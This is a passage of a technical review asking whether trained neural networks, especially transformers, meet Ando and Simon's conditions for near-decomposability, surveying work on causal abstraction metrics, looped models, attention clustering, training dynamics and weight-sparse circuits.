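Researchers often have a proposed coarse model and need to tell whether it is right. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures for this purpose, using ten simulated systems with well-established coarse descriptions. These include a gas, a predator–prey population, spreading heat, a network of genes, a small neural network built to sort numbers, and a 6502 microprocessor. The study also includes invalid versions of each system, made by altering one of the models, the map between them, or the conditions under which the description holds.

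A good measure had to give a rescaled error of at most 0.10 for a valid description and at least 0.15 for an invalid one. Méloux and colleagues based these thresholds on scores from the same systems, so the success rates may be somewhat inflated. Six separate tests are more informative. In each, the invalid description either matched the system's ordinary behaviour or failed only under particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues ran each test 100 times and checked whether a measure gave significantly different scores to the valid and invalid descriptions. Measures based on ordinary behaviour, on how outputs respond to inputs, or on shared information did not consistently distinguish the two.

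Only their own measure, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, passed all six tests, and it did so in both of its versions. It samples interventions, follows the two routes for each, and averages the differences between the results. It also disturbs the variables that the coarse description leaves out, to check that they have no influence. Without this check, the measure missed two of the six faults. Another measure, popular in research on neural networks, detected two of the six. It copies part of the internal state from one run into another and checks only the output.

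For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an invalid description almost every time, though the gas needed more. The number depends mainly on how rarely the description is wrong. In sorting networks of increasing size, Méloux and colleagues tested a false description that failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest. This happened less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. A description that is wrong for one input in a thousand would take about a thousand interventions to expose.

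These tests show that the measure can detect faults deliberately introduced into a known description. Finding a good description of an unfamiliar system is harder, partly because a sufficiently complicated value map might pass the test without being a useful explanation, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Their study also used only deterministic coarse models in which each variable stood for a separate group of detailed variables, so the results may not carry over to aggregates that share components.

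## Can a trained network satisfy the theorem's conditions?

A single pass through an ordinary trained network does not meet the conditions of Ando and Simon's theorems, mainly because every layer applies a different rule. Three related processes repeat a rule, at least roughly, and each meets some of the conditions. A *looped* network sends its state through the same layers repeatedly, a language model generates text one piece at a time, and training adjusts the weights over many similar steps. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the theorems and from published results on particular points.

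| Condition | Single pass | Looped network | Text generation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every step | No | Yes, while the input stays the same | Yes, but on a growing text | Roughly, over short stretches |
| Weak coupling between blocks | Varies between networks | Not established | An assumption in theory | Yes, between neurons of a layer |
| Fast settling inside blocks | Not necessary for the task | Often, but the whole state settles at once | Not for single texts, perhaps for probabilities | Not in the steepest directions |
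| One slow mode per block | Unlikely | Possible by design | An assumption in theory | Unlikely |
| Long enough window | About 100 steps at most | As many loops as one likes | Depends on the length of the text | Over a million steps in some cases |

### Layers as time steps

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Every layer adds an update to these lists:

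x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)),

where ℓ is the number of the layer. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reads this equation as one step of a dynamic system, with the layer number as time. The difficulty is the subscript on f, because each layer has its own weights. Ando and Simon's argument depends on the powers of a single matrix, whose modes keep their shape from step to step. A product of different matrices generally has no such modes.

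Combining steps that have different blocks may also remove the block structure. Suppose one step moves a walker at random between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, and the next step does the same between states 1 and 3 or between states 2 and 4. Each step is completely decomposable, but a walker who starts in state 1 is equally likely to be in any of the four states after both steps.

The conclusion might still hold if every layer had the same blocks, with weak coupling between them and quick mixing within them. After a few layers, a block's past would matter only through its total, and an analyst could predict the totals with a different aggregate matrix for each layer. This extends Yu and colleagues' argument about retention and mixing, but is not one of their results.

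Measurements on real transformers give little support to the idea that patterns persist through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the *Jacobian* of every layer in three language models. This matrix lists how a small change in each incoming number affects each outgoing one. The directions of one layer's largest effects matched the next layer's most sensitive directions hardly better than random directions would. The Jacobians also changed with depth, from mostly rotation in the early layers to nearly symmetric stretching in the late ones. These results don't rule out shared blocks, but they mean that the dominant pattern in one layer is usually not dominant in the next.

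Depth is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the open language model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 93 layers. For the four-state chain with crossing entries of about 0.003, 93 steps would cover the whole short-run equilibrium, from step 6 to step 35, and the start of the long-run dynamics. The slow mode would lose about a quarter of its size by step 93. To fade within nine layers by the same standard as before, the fast modes need eigenvalues below about 0.55. To keep nine tenths of their size through all 93 layers, the slow modes need eigenvalues of at least 0.9989. In GPT-2, an older model with twelve layers, blocks that settled as fast as those of the four-state chain would need half the layers to do so.

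But the activations may never settle. Training rewards the right output after the last layer, and the state can keep changing until then.

### Networks that repeat their layers

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so its rule is fixed. Its activations are the variables, and the weights between groups of units couple the groups. When the network reads a sentence, each new word disturbs its state, much as an experimenter who keeps returning the walker to state 1 prevents a block from settling. Researchers can still study the behaviour between disturbances. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, cite work by Sussillo and Barak that described trained recurrent networks through their fixed points and the approximately linear behaviour near them.

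In a looped language model, the state passes repeatedly through the same layers while the input stays the same. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on mathematics problems. Three quickly approached a fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so a settled model still moved through the same cycle of states on every loop.

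The theorem requires a system to settle, but it also requires a slow mode that an aggregate variable can represent. In three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update was between 0.45 and 0.52 in absolute value. At 0.52, a deviation shrinks to less than 0.5% of its original size in nine loops. If the linear part alone determined the dynamics, all deviations would fade quickly, leaving no slow mode, and the system would go almost straight to its long-run equilibrium.

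The nonlinear part can add slower modes. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) studied small looped networks in which each channel, or position in a token's list of numbers, keeps a set fraction of its previous value. When all channels keep the same fraction, that fraction is an eigenvalue of the complete update. In tests where the fraction differed between channels, one slow channel was enough to bring the largest eigenvalue close to 1. A designer could therefore deliberately give such a network a slow mode, although a slow channel alone is not a block with an internal equilibrium.

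Eigenvalues can also be a misleading guide to when the fast modes have gone. Buehlmaier gives the example of the matrix

| | Variable 1 now | Variable 2 now |
|---|---|---|
| **Variable 1 next** | 0.9 | 5 |
| **Variable 2 next** | 0 | 0.9 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every deviation eventually disappears. But a deviation of 1 in the second variable produces one of 5 in the first after one step, and one of about 19 after nine. Powers of 0.9 fall below 0.005 at step 51, but the first variable's deviation is still 1.3 then and doesn't fall below 0.005 until step 112. Matrices that allow such temporary growth are *non-normal*. Fernando and Guitchounts found strong non-normality in the layers of ordinary language models, and Buehlmaier found it at the fixed points of looped ones.

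The useful part of the computation may come before the state settles. One of Buehlmaier's networks learned a copying task and had a stable fixed point, but it gave the right answer only when it ran for the number of loops used in training, give or take a few. An aggregate model that became accurate only after the blocks had settled would miss that answer.

Different tokens may also settle at different times, in which case no single T1 describes the model. In most language models a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, which is called *causal attention*. This is the kind of one-way influence that Fisher and Ando studied, but without any feedback. Buehlmaier shows that the eigenvalues of the whole update are then those of the separate tokens, however strongly earlier tokens affect later ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in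 the looped model Huginn settled after different numbers of loops, and that a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with its settling time.

### Attention as interacting particles

The closest published counterpart to Ando and Simon's sequence of times comes from a simplified theory of *attention*, the operation by which tokens exchange information. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a point on a sphere that moves towards a weighted average of all the points. The weight token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ), where xᵢ·xⱼ is 1 if the two points coincide and 0 if they lie at right angles. A larger β shifts more of the weight to similar tokens.

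Tokens that start in well-separated groups provably gather into tight clusters by a time T1, and the clusters stay apart until at least a time T2, which grows exponentially with β. This result confirmed an expectation stated in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters had formed by about time 9, lasted until about time 356, and later merged. With causal attention, *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) reports that 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and that these had hardly moved by time 500.

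These weights imply a coupling strength. Let α be the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ for tokens in the two nearest clusters. The weight a token gives each member of the other cluster is e^(−(1−α)β) times the weight it gives a member of its own. For clusters at right angles, this factor is 0.018 at β = 4 and 0.0003 at β = 8. Geshkovski and colleagues' lower bound on T2 is proportional to the inverse of this factor, just as T2 in the four-state chain is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Identifying the factor with ε is an inference, but it explains why both theories predict a long intermediate period.

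But the two theories have different blocks. In the attention model, the blocks are groups of tokens determined by the tokens' starting positions, so a different sentence may produce different blocks in the same network. The model also omits the separate weights of each layer and the part of a transformer that processes tokens one at a time. Clustering may not require a fixed rule, though. For a minimal model in which attention changes over time, *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) proves that every trajectory, with at most one exception, still approaches one of two end points.

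It is also unclear how many layers correspond to one unit of time. If one layer does, clusters like those in the simulation would form in the first tenth of a 93-layer model and persist through its last layer. If each layer instead corresponds to 0.1 units, the step size used in the simulation, they would form only around layer 90.

Farid compared the theory with GPT-2, using a measure of alignment that is 1 when all tokens point in the same direction. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Training had therefore removed the gradual rise in overall alignment, but this measure can't show whether the tokens formed several separate clusters.

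### Generating text

A language model generates text by running through all its layers, sampling a token from the resulting probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The weights don't change, so the rule is fixed. But as Farid points out, the state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier value. An analyst who wants a fixed set of states has to ignore most of the earlier text.

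*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers as a Markov chain. Each state is an assertion, such as a sentence or an equation, and the next assertion depends only on the present one. Easy steps connect assertions within dense clusters. Hard steps, such as applying a relevant theorem, lead from one cluster to another with a probability of order ε. This makes the chain nearly decomposable, and the paper uses Meyer's stochastic complement to analyse it.

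With K clusters of about M states each, the average time to reach a distant conclusion grows as KM/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The chain mixes quickly inside a cluster, so it spends about 1/M of its time at any given exit, leaves from there with probability of order ε, and must make on the order of K such crossings. Kim and colleagues also define a smaller chain with one state per cluster. It preserves the probability of reaching one cluster before returning to another, but it can't reproduce the movement between clusters exactly, because that movement is generally not a Markov chain. These proofs assume the cluster structure and don't show that real reasoning has it. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sorted the reasoning steps of several language models into clusters and estimated a matrix of transition probabilities between them. Such a matrix can be estimated for any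 grouping, so it doesn't by itself establish weak coupling or a spectral gap.

Repetition loops, in which a model keeps repeating the same words, are a better-measured example of a long-lived state. The *temperature* T controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Farid found that in twelve loops of GPT-2 at low temperature, the chance of escape during one cycle was roughly proportional to e^(−g/T), where g is the model's score for the repeated token minus its score for the highest-scoring alternative. This factor acts as a coupling strength that the user can adjust. With g = 3, it is 0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0025 at 0.5.

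The loop still differs from one of Ando and Simon's blocks in two ways. The difference g grows as the loop continues and then levels off, so the chance of escape depends on how long the model has been repeating itself. And a loop of several tokens doesn't reach an internal equilibrium, because the text is always at a definite point in the cycle. Counting a whole cycle as one step solves only the second problem.

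Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and followed the state of the newest token as the model generated text. The trajectories separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region, which the researchers interpret as chaos. This is strong evidence against describing a single text by activations that settle, but weaker evidence about whether probabilities settle. In the four-state chain, the walker never settles either, but the probabilities of finding it in each state do. Testing whether the probabilities of different kinds of text settle within clusters would require many runs from each starting point.

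### Training as the dynamic process

During training the variables are the weights and the clock counts adjustments. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step moves every weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, or *loss*, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Near a minimum of the loss, the deviations d from it follow an approximately linear rule:

d(t+1) = (1 − ηH) d(t),

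where 1 is the identity matrix and H is the *Hessian*, which records how the slope of the loss for one weight changes when another weight changes. Entries of ηH that connect two groups of weights are the coupling between them.

Weak coupling has experimental support here. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that a single layer's part of the Hessian is nearly block diagonal, with one block for each neuron's incoming weights, and stays that way through training. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the number of classes a network has to distinguish as one of the main causes of this structure.

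The other conditions are harder to meet. A direction in which the loss has curvature h gives an eigenvalue of 1 − ηh. With η = 0.01, the eigenvalue is 0.4 for a steep direction with curvature 60 and 0.999 for a flat one with curvature 0.1. A neuron whose weights have many flat directions therefore has many slow modes, however weakly it is coupled to other neurons. Deviations in the steepest directions may not fade either. Farid explains that gradient descent on the full training data tends to raise the largest curvature to about 2/η. The eigenvalue is then about −1, so the deviation changes sign at every step and hardly shrinks. In Farid's experiment on a small transformer, several curvatures were 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η. Under the linear rule, the eigenvalues would be between −1.10 and −1.28 and the deviations would grow without limit, which did not happen. The linear approximation is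 therefore inadequate in the directions that should supply the fast modes.

Training lasts long enough, since OLMo 3 7B, one of the models in Fernando and Guitchounts' study, trained for 1.41 million steps. But the Hessian changes during training, so the linear rule holds only for short stretches. Even if training were nearly decomposable, the network's computation might not be, because two neurons' weights can change almost independently during training while the neurons still exchange strong signals whenever the network is in use.

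### The choice of variables

Every test of weak coupling depends on which variables one chooses. Suppose two variables x and y are strongly coupled, with each keeping half its value at every step and receiving 0.4 of the other's. Their sum is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step and their difference by 0.1. Neither the sum nor the difference affects the other, so the system is completely decomposable when written in those two variables.

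The same is possible for any linear map that has a full set of eigenvectors. If the modes are the variables, the matrix is diagonal and the coupling strength is zero. Maps with complex eigenvalues separate into pairs of real variables instead of single ones. Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues in their averaged Jacobians were complex, so a typical layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers per token, would separate into about 2,000 rotating pairs and some 80 single variables. A claim that a layer is nearly decomposable in *some* set of variables is therefore almost empty. (The pairs would generally be different in the next layer.)

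Units of measurement also matter. In Buehlmaier's two-variable matrix, measuring the second variable in units a thousand times smaller turns the 5 into 0.005 without changing the system. Probabilities share a natural scale, but activations often do not. For example, many networks use neurons that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 does not change the network's output.

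Weak coupling is informative only if something else determines the variables and their scale, as the cubicles and the thermometer do in Simon's building. In a network, the candidate variables include single units, tokens, and directions in the activations that researchers can identify and alter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network need not have one true decomposition, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention for a given purpose. This is reasonable, but it makes choosing the variables before measuring their coupling more important, because an unrestricted search will always find some that barely interact.

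### Several numbers per block

A block's total can hide a difference that later layers need. Suppose a block in a language model records whether a subject is singular (0) or plural (1) and whether a verb is in the present (0) or past (1), and later layers use both facts. The total is 1 for both a singular subject with a past verb and a plural subject with a present verb, so later layers cannot distinguish these cases from the total alone. The block has to pass on both numbers, and each must last until later layers use it, so in the theorem's terms the block has two slow modes.

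A block in a real network has room for many more slow modes. The model card for *Kimi K3*, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, lists a width of 7,168 numbers per token. If these numbers formed 64 blocks of 112, keeping one slow mode per block would leave 64 aggregate variables. Iwasaki and Bhandari's extension allows several slow modes per block. Keeping 50 would leave 3,200 variables, and each entry of the aggregate matrix would become a 50-by-50 table.

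One number can be enough in special cases. A diffusion language model repeatedly refines a whole passage, and some versions feed each estimate back into the next refinement. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that when this feedback is approximated as linear and the approximation has a spectral gap, the remaining deviation ends up along a single direction.

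Ordinary transformers also appear to narrow the changes that pass through them. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers in Llama 3.1 8B and found that a small change at the input could affect the output along only about seven effective directions out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, this number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. Their count weights directions by the square of their strength, so a direction a tenth as strong as another counts only a hundredth as much, though later computation might still use it. The count is therefore not an upper limit on how many independent features a pass can transmit, although they regard it as one.

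Much of this narrowing depends on how the modes combine within and across layers, which Ando and Simon's theorems don't describe. Removing the non-normal part of every layer while keeping its eigenvalues raised the number for Llama from about seven to 45, so a gap between slow and fast modes isn't the main cause.

Allowing several slow modes per block also changes the role of weak coupling. Any stable linear system with a spectral gap has a smaller description in terms of its slow modes, whether or not its variables form blocks. Weak coupling places each variable in that smaller description within a particular block, so someone who wants to change the variable knows which part of the system to act on.

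## What do experiments show about separable parts in trained networks?

A part of a trained network can be separable in several senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Its links to the rest of the network may be weak. It may still perform its function when researchers switch off everything else. Or the rest of the network may depend on it only through a summary of its state. Ando and Simon derived this last property from weak links between blocks combined with fast settling inside them. Most experiments on neural networks have measured either the strength of the links or how well the part functions.

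### Clusters of weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for weak links in networks that classify images. They measured the strength of the link between two neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of its weight, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its neurons' total link strength that goes to neurons in other clusters. Their score, the *normalized cut*, is the sum of these shares, or 12 times the average share. If every neuron's links were spread evenly over 12 equal clusters, the average share would be about 92 per cent.

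The algorithm uses the slow modes of a random walker, like the methods described earlier for finding unlabelled blocks. The average share is the chance that this walker, placed in a randomly chosen cluster, leaves that cluster at the next step.

As a baseline, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, at least 50 times per network, and clustered each shuffled network. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. In the table, *pruned* networks have had their smallest weights set to zero until 90 per cent of all weights are zero, and *dropout* means switching off random neurons during training. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

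| Network and task | Strength leaving clusters, trained | Strength leaving clusters, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Same, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Same, dropout and pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG, small photographs, dropout and pruned | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| Inception-V3, large photographs | 24.2% | 24.5% |

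Every digit network in the first three rows was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions, so training arranges the weights into groups to some extent. But the groups are still strongly linked. A walker in the pruned digit network leaves its cluster 74 per cent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in the four-state chain. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Inception-V3 has the lowest share by far, but its shuffled versions score almost the same, so its clusters must come mainly from the wiring its designers chose, not from training.

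Training seems to produce clusters only when the network learns something. Networks that failed to learn random labels for 60,000 random images were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When the task was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled versions.

These measurements describe the weights, not what the clusters do. Filan and colleagues indirectly tested whether function explains the clustering by training networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one version the answer was the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. Pruned networks trained on sums were 6.0 percentage points below their shuffled baseline, compared with 0.9 points for the others. But when pictures of clothing replaced the digits, the two gaps were nearly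 the same, at 3.4 and 2.9 points.

Another test went against the hypothesis. If different regions of a network specialised in different inputs, a network trained on a mixture of digits and simple line patterns should be more clustered than a network trained on either alone, but its clustering score fell between the other two. The study also cites 2019 work by Lu and Ester that found functionally related groups of neurons in a hidden layer, but grouped them by their activity rather than by their weights.

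### Penalising links between groups

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clustered by adding a training penalty that pushed three of the random walker's eigenvalues towards 1. They first rescaled each neuron's weights to a standard size, so that rescaling alone could not reduce the penalty.

They tested the penalty on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, averaging over ten training runs:

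| Training | Strength leaving clusters | Shuffled baseline | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| With penalty | 74.4% | 67.8% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 59.3% | 61.9% | 93.4% |
| With penalty, pruned | 45.9% | 52.6% | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the error rate rises from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, an increase of more than half, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as small. Without pruning, accuracy does not fall, but the shuffled networks are more clustered than the trained ones. The penalty apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than it arranged them into groups.

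A method that needed less computation worked better. Before training, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten labels, multiplied weights between different labels by 0.6 and multiplied weights within a label by 4.6. They then trained as usual. In the pruned digit networks with four hidden layers, the share of link strength that crossed between clusters fell from 74 to 48 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent. The method had little effect on convolutional networks. A digit classifier can therefore work about equally well with much less linking between its clusters than ordinary training produces. Even the improved networks are far from weakly coupled, since almost half of their link strength still crosses between clusters.

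### Transformers with mostly zero weights

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they removed most links by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for *circuits*, small sets of components that can perform a task without the rest. The 20 tasks were simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that still reached a fixed level of performance with all other components held at their average activations. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer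 that predicted code about equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later *attention head* (one of several units in a layer that move information between tokens) copies this information to the end of the text. This is good evidence that the circuit functions independently on that task, but weaker evidence that it is separate from the rest of the network, because its four main components have 41 connections in all and the circuit uses only 9. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

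That bracket circuit is also the clearest case of dependence through a summary. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and writes the result into a single channel, which a later head uses to choose between the two. The average is an aggregate variable that discards the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the model treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. The summary found in the circuit thus correctly predicted new errors, even though the components involved were not weakly linked to the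 rest.

A network can also have few links without having weakly linked blocks. Suppose that each of 1,000 neurons has links of equal strength to four others chosen at random. More than 99 per cent of the possible links are missing, but there are no blocks. After 1, the largest eigenvalue of a random walk on such a network is about 0.87, and the others follow it without a gap. Within about 30 steps, the walker's position is almost independent of its starting point. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the links missing from their models were mostly between groups.

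Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models trained this way need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. They had difficulty scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. An online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, defends the method as a simple way to guarantee that components have few interactions, but calls the amount of computation it requires terrible. Later models of this kind are still small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one with five layers and 256 numbers per token, trained on simple children's stories, and acknowledges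 that the model's capacity limits how abstract its concepts can be.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

A search may find a small circuit that performs a task accurately but doesn't reflect how the network performs it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three tasks with English sentences. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although on one task the advantage was slight and appeared in only two of the sparse models. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The corresponding sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

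Another of Drori's tests shows how misleading such a circuit can be. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should refer to Leo, the first person named. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed with a shortcut, using only the second name and choosing the other gender. Drori ran the search 100 times on such opposite-gender sentences, and 77 runs reached the required performance. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time in those cases, so it can't have been using the shortcut.

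Drori faults the search method, not sparse training. Part of the problem may also be that he set the disabled components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages, which usually gave much larger circuits in Drori's tests. But both methods hold the rest of the network in one artificial state. To establish that a circuit works independently, researchers would have to vary the rest of the network and check that the circuit's result stays the same. A reader of Drori's post similarly recommends disabling randomly or adversarially chosen subsets of the other components.

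Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose a task in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text, if at most a quarter of the effect occurred at positions the rule excluded, and if the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. The rates below count only nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on ten further samples of text.

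| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a type of text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. Still, about 85 to 90 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no such rule, so most individual weights do not have a simple function that holds across all the text a model processes.

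*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes existing models sparser through additional training that restricts which tokens exchange information. In GPT-2, the heads that mattered most for two standard tasks before this training overlapped by only about 40 to 50 per cent with those that mattered most afterwards. According to the paper, this is expected because the training is meant to reorganise the computation. Finding separable parts in the new model is therefore poor evidence that the old one had the same parts. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model together with translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel and translated the change, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example,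 and they call these results preliminary.

### One component for each class

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explicit test of whether a classifier can be divided into working parts. A classifier gives each possible class a score and chooses the class with the highest. The method makes one component per class by keeping some of the network's neurons or channels and removing the others, without changing the remaining weights. Each component scores its own class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

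The test concentrates on inputs near the *decision boundary*, where a small change could lead to a different answer. In practice, these are the 20 per cent of inputs for which the two highest scores are closest. A network passes if three conditions hold:

- The combined components disagree with the original on at most 10 per cent of these inputs, after an allowance for sampling error.
- For any two components, the units they share make up at most half of all the units that either uses.
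- Every component leaves out at least 30 per cent of the network's units.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on BERT-small, a language transformer, and on two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. Their goal was to remove half the units from each component.

| Model | Task | Disagreement, with allowance | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
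| BERT-small | 14 categories of text (DBPedia-14) | 6.4% | 0.36 | Passes |
| BERT-small | 4 news topics (AG News) | 24.7% | 0.40 | Fails |
| ResNet-34 | 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fails |
| DeiT-small | 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fails |

Pruning can easily preserve a network's answers without separating it into distinct components. Wanda, an existing pruning method that can remove single weights, produced components that gave different answers from BERT-small on only 1 per cent of boundary inputs in the 14-category task. But the components had an overlap of 0.99, so all 14 were nearly identical. In the image models, every setting that preserved the answers also produced components that overlapped almost completely.

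Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely pass and that vision models often fail because of how they represent information. Their results support the claim about vision models better than the one about language transformers, because they tested only one language model on two tasks, and it failed one of them. They acknowledge that the two language tasks differ in subject matter and vocabulary as well as in the number of classes. The same caution applies to comparing either task with a set of photographs.

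The overlap condition is also weaker than it looks. Two components that each kept a random half of the units would share a quarter of all units and use three quarters between them, an overlap of one third. The largest overlap in the successful case is 0.36, slightly above this, which means the two most similar components have about 53 per cent of their units in common. With 14 components that each keep half the network, an average unit belongs to seven of them, so the components are different selections from the same network rather than separate blocks.

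Some components also perform poorly by themselves. In the task that passed, the disagreement for single classes ranged from 2 to 51 per cent, and the combined prediction did well because the other components could make up for the errors. The study therefore tests whether components can function independently, which they partly can, but not whether the links between them are weak. It covers only classifiers with a fixed list of answers, so it does not show how a model that generates text would divide.

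### Neurons, heads, layers and experts

In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue that the visible parts of a transformer do not work well as blocks. A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Layers are too coarse, because some representations appear to extend over several of them. Williams and colleagues likewise write that neurons, weights and heads often fail to match meaningful functions.

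Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer evidence for treating neurons as the parts. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They compared neurons with features from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-describe activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With everything else held at its average, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and disabling those neurons removed it. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

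Earlier comparisons used the numbers that a group of neurons jointly sends to the rest of the network. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation before these contributions are combined, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that individual neurons have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This gives a reason, independent of any measured coupling, to prefer the individual activations to the many other sets of variables that describe the same layer.

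The result is compatible with Sharkey and colleagues' argument, because a neuron can have a clear role in verb agreement and several other roles elsewhere. The 200 or so neurons that suffice for one grammatical task are a working part for that task, but the experiment doesn't show that they are weakly linked to other neurons or that the rest of the model uses only a summary of their activity.

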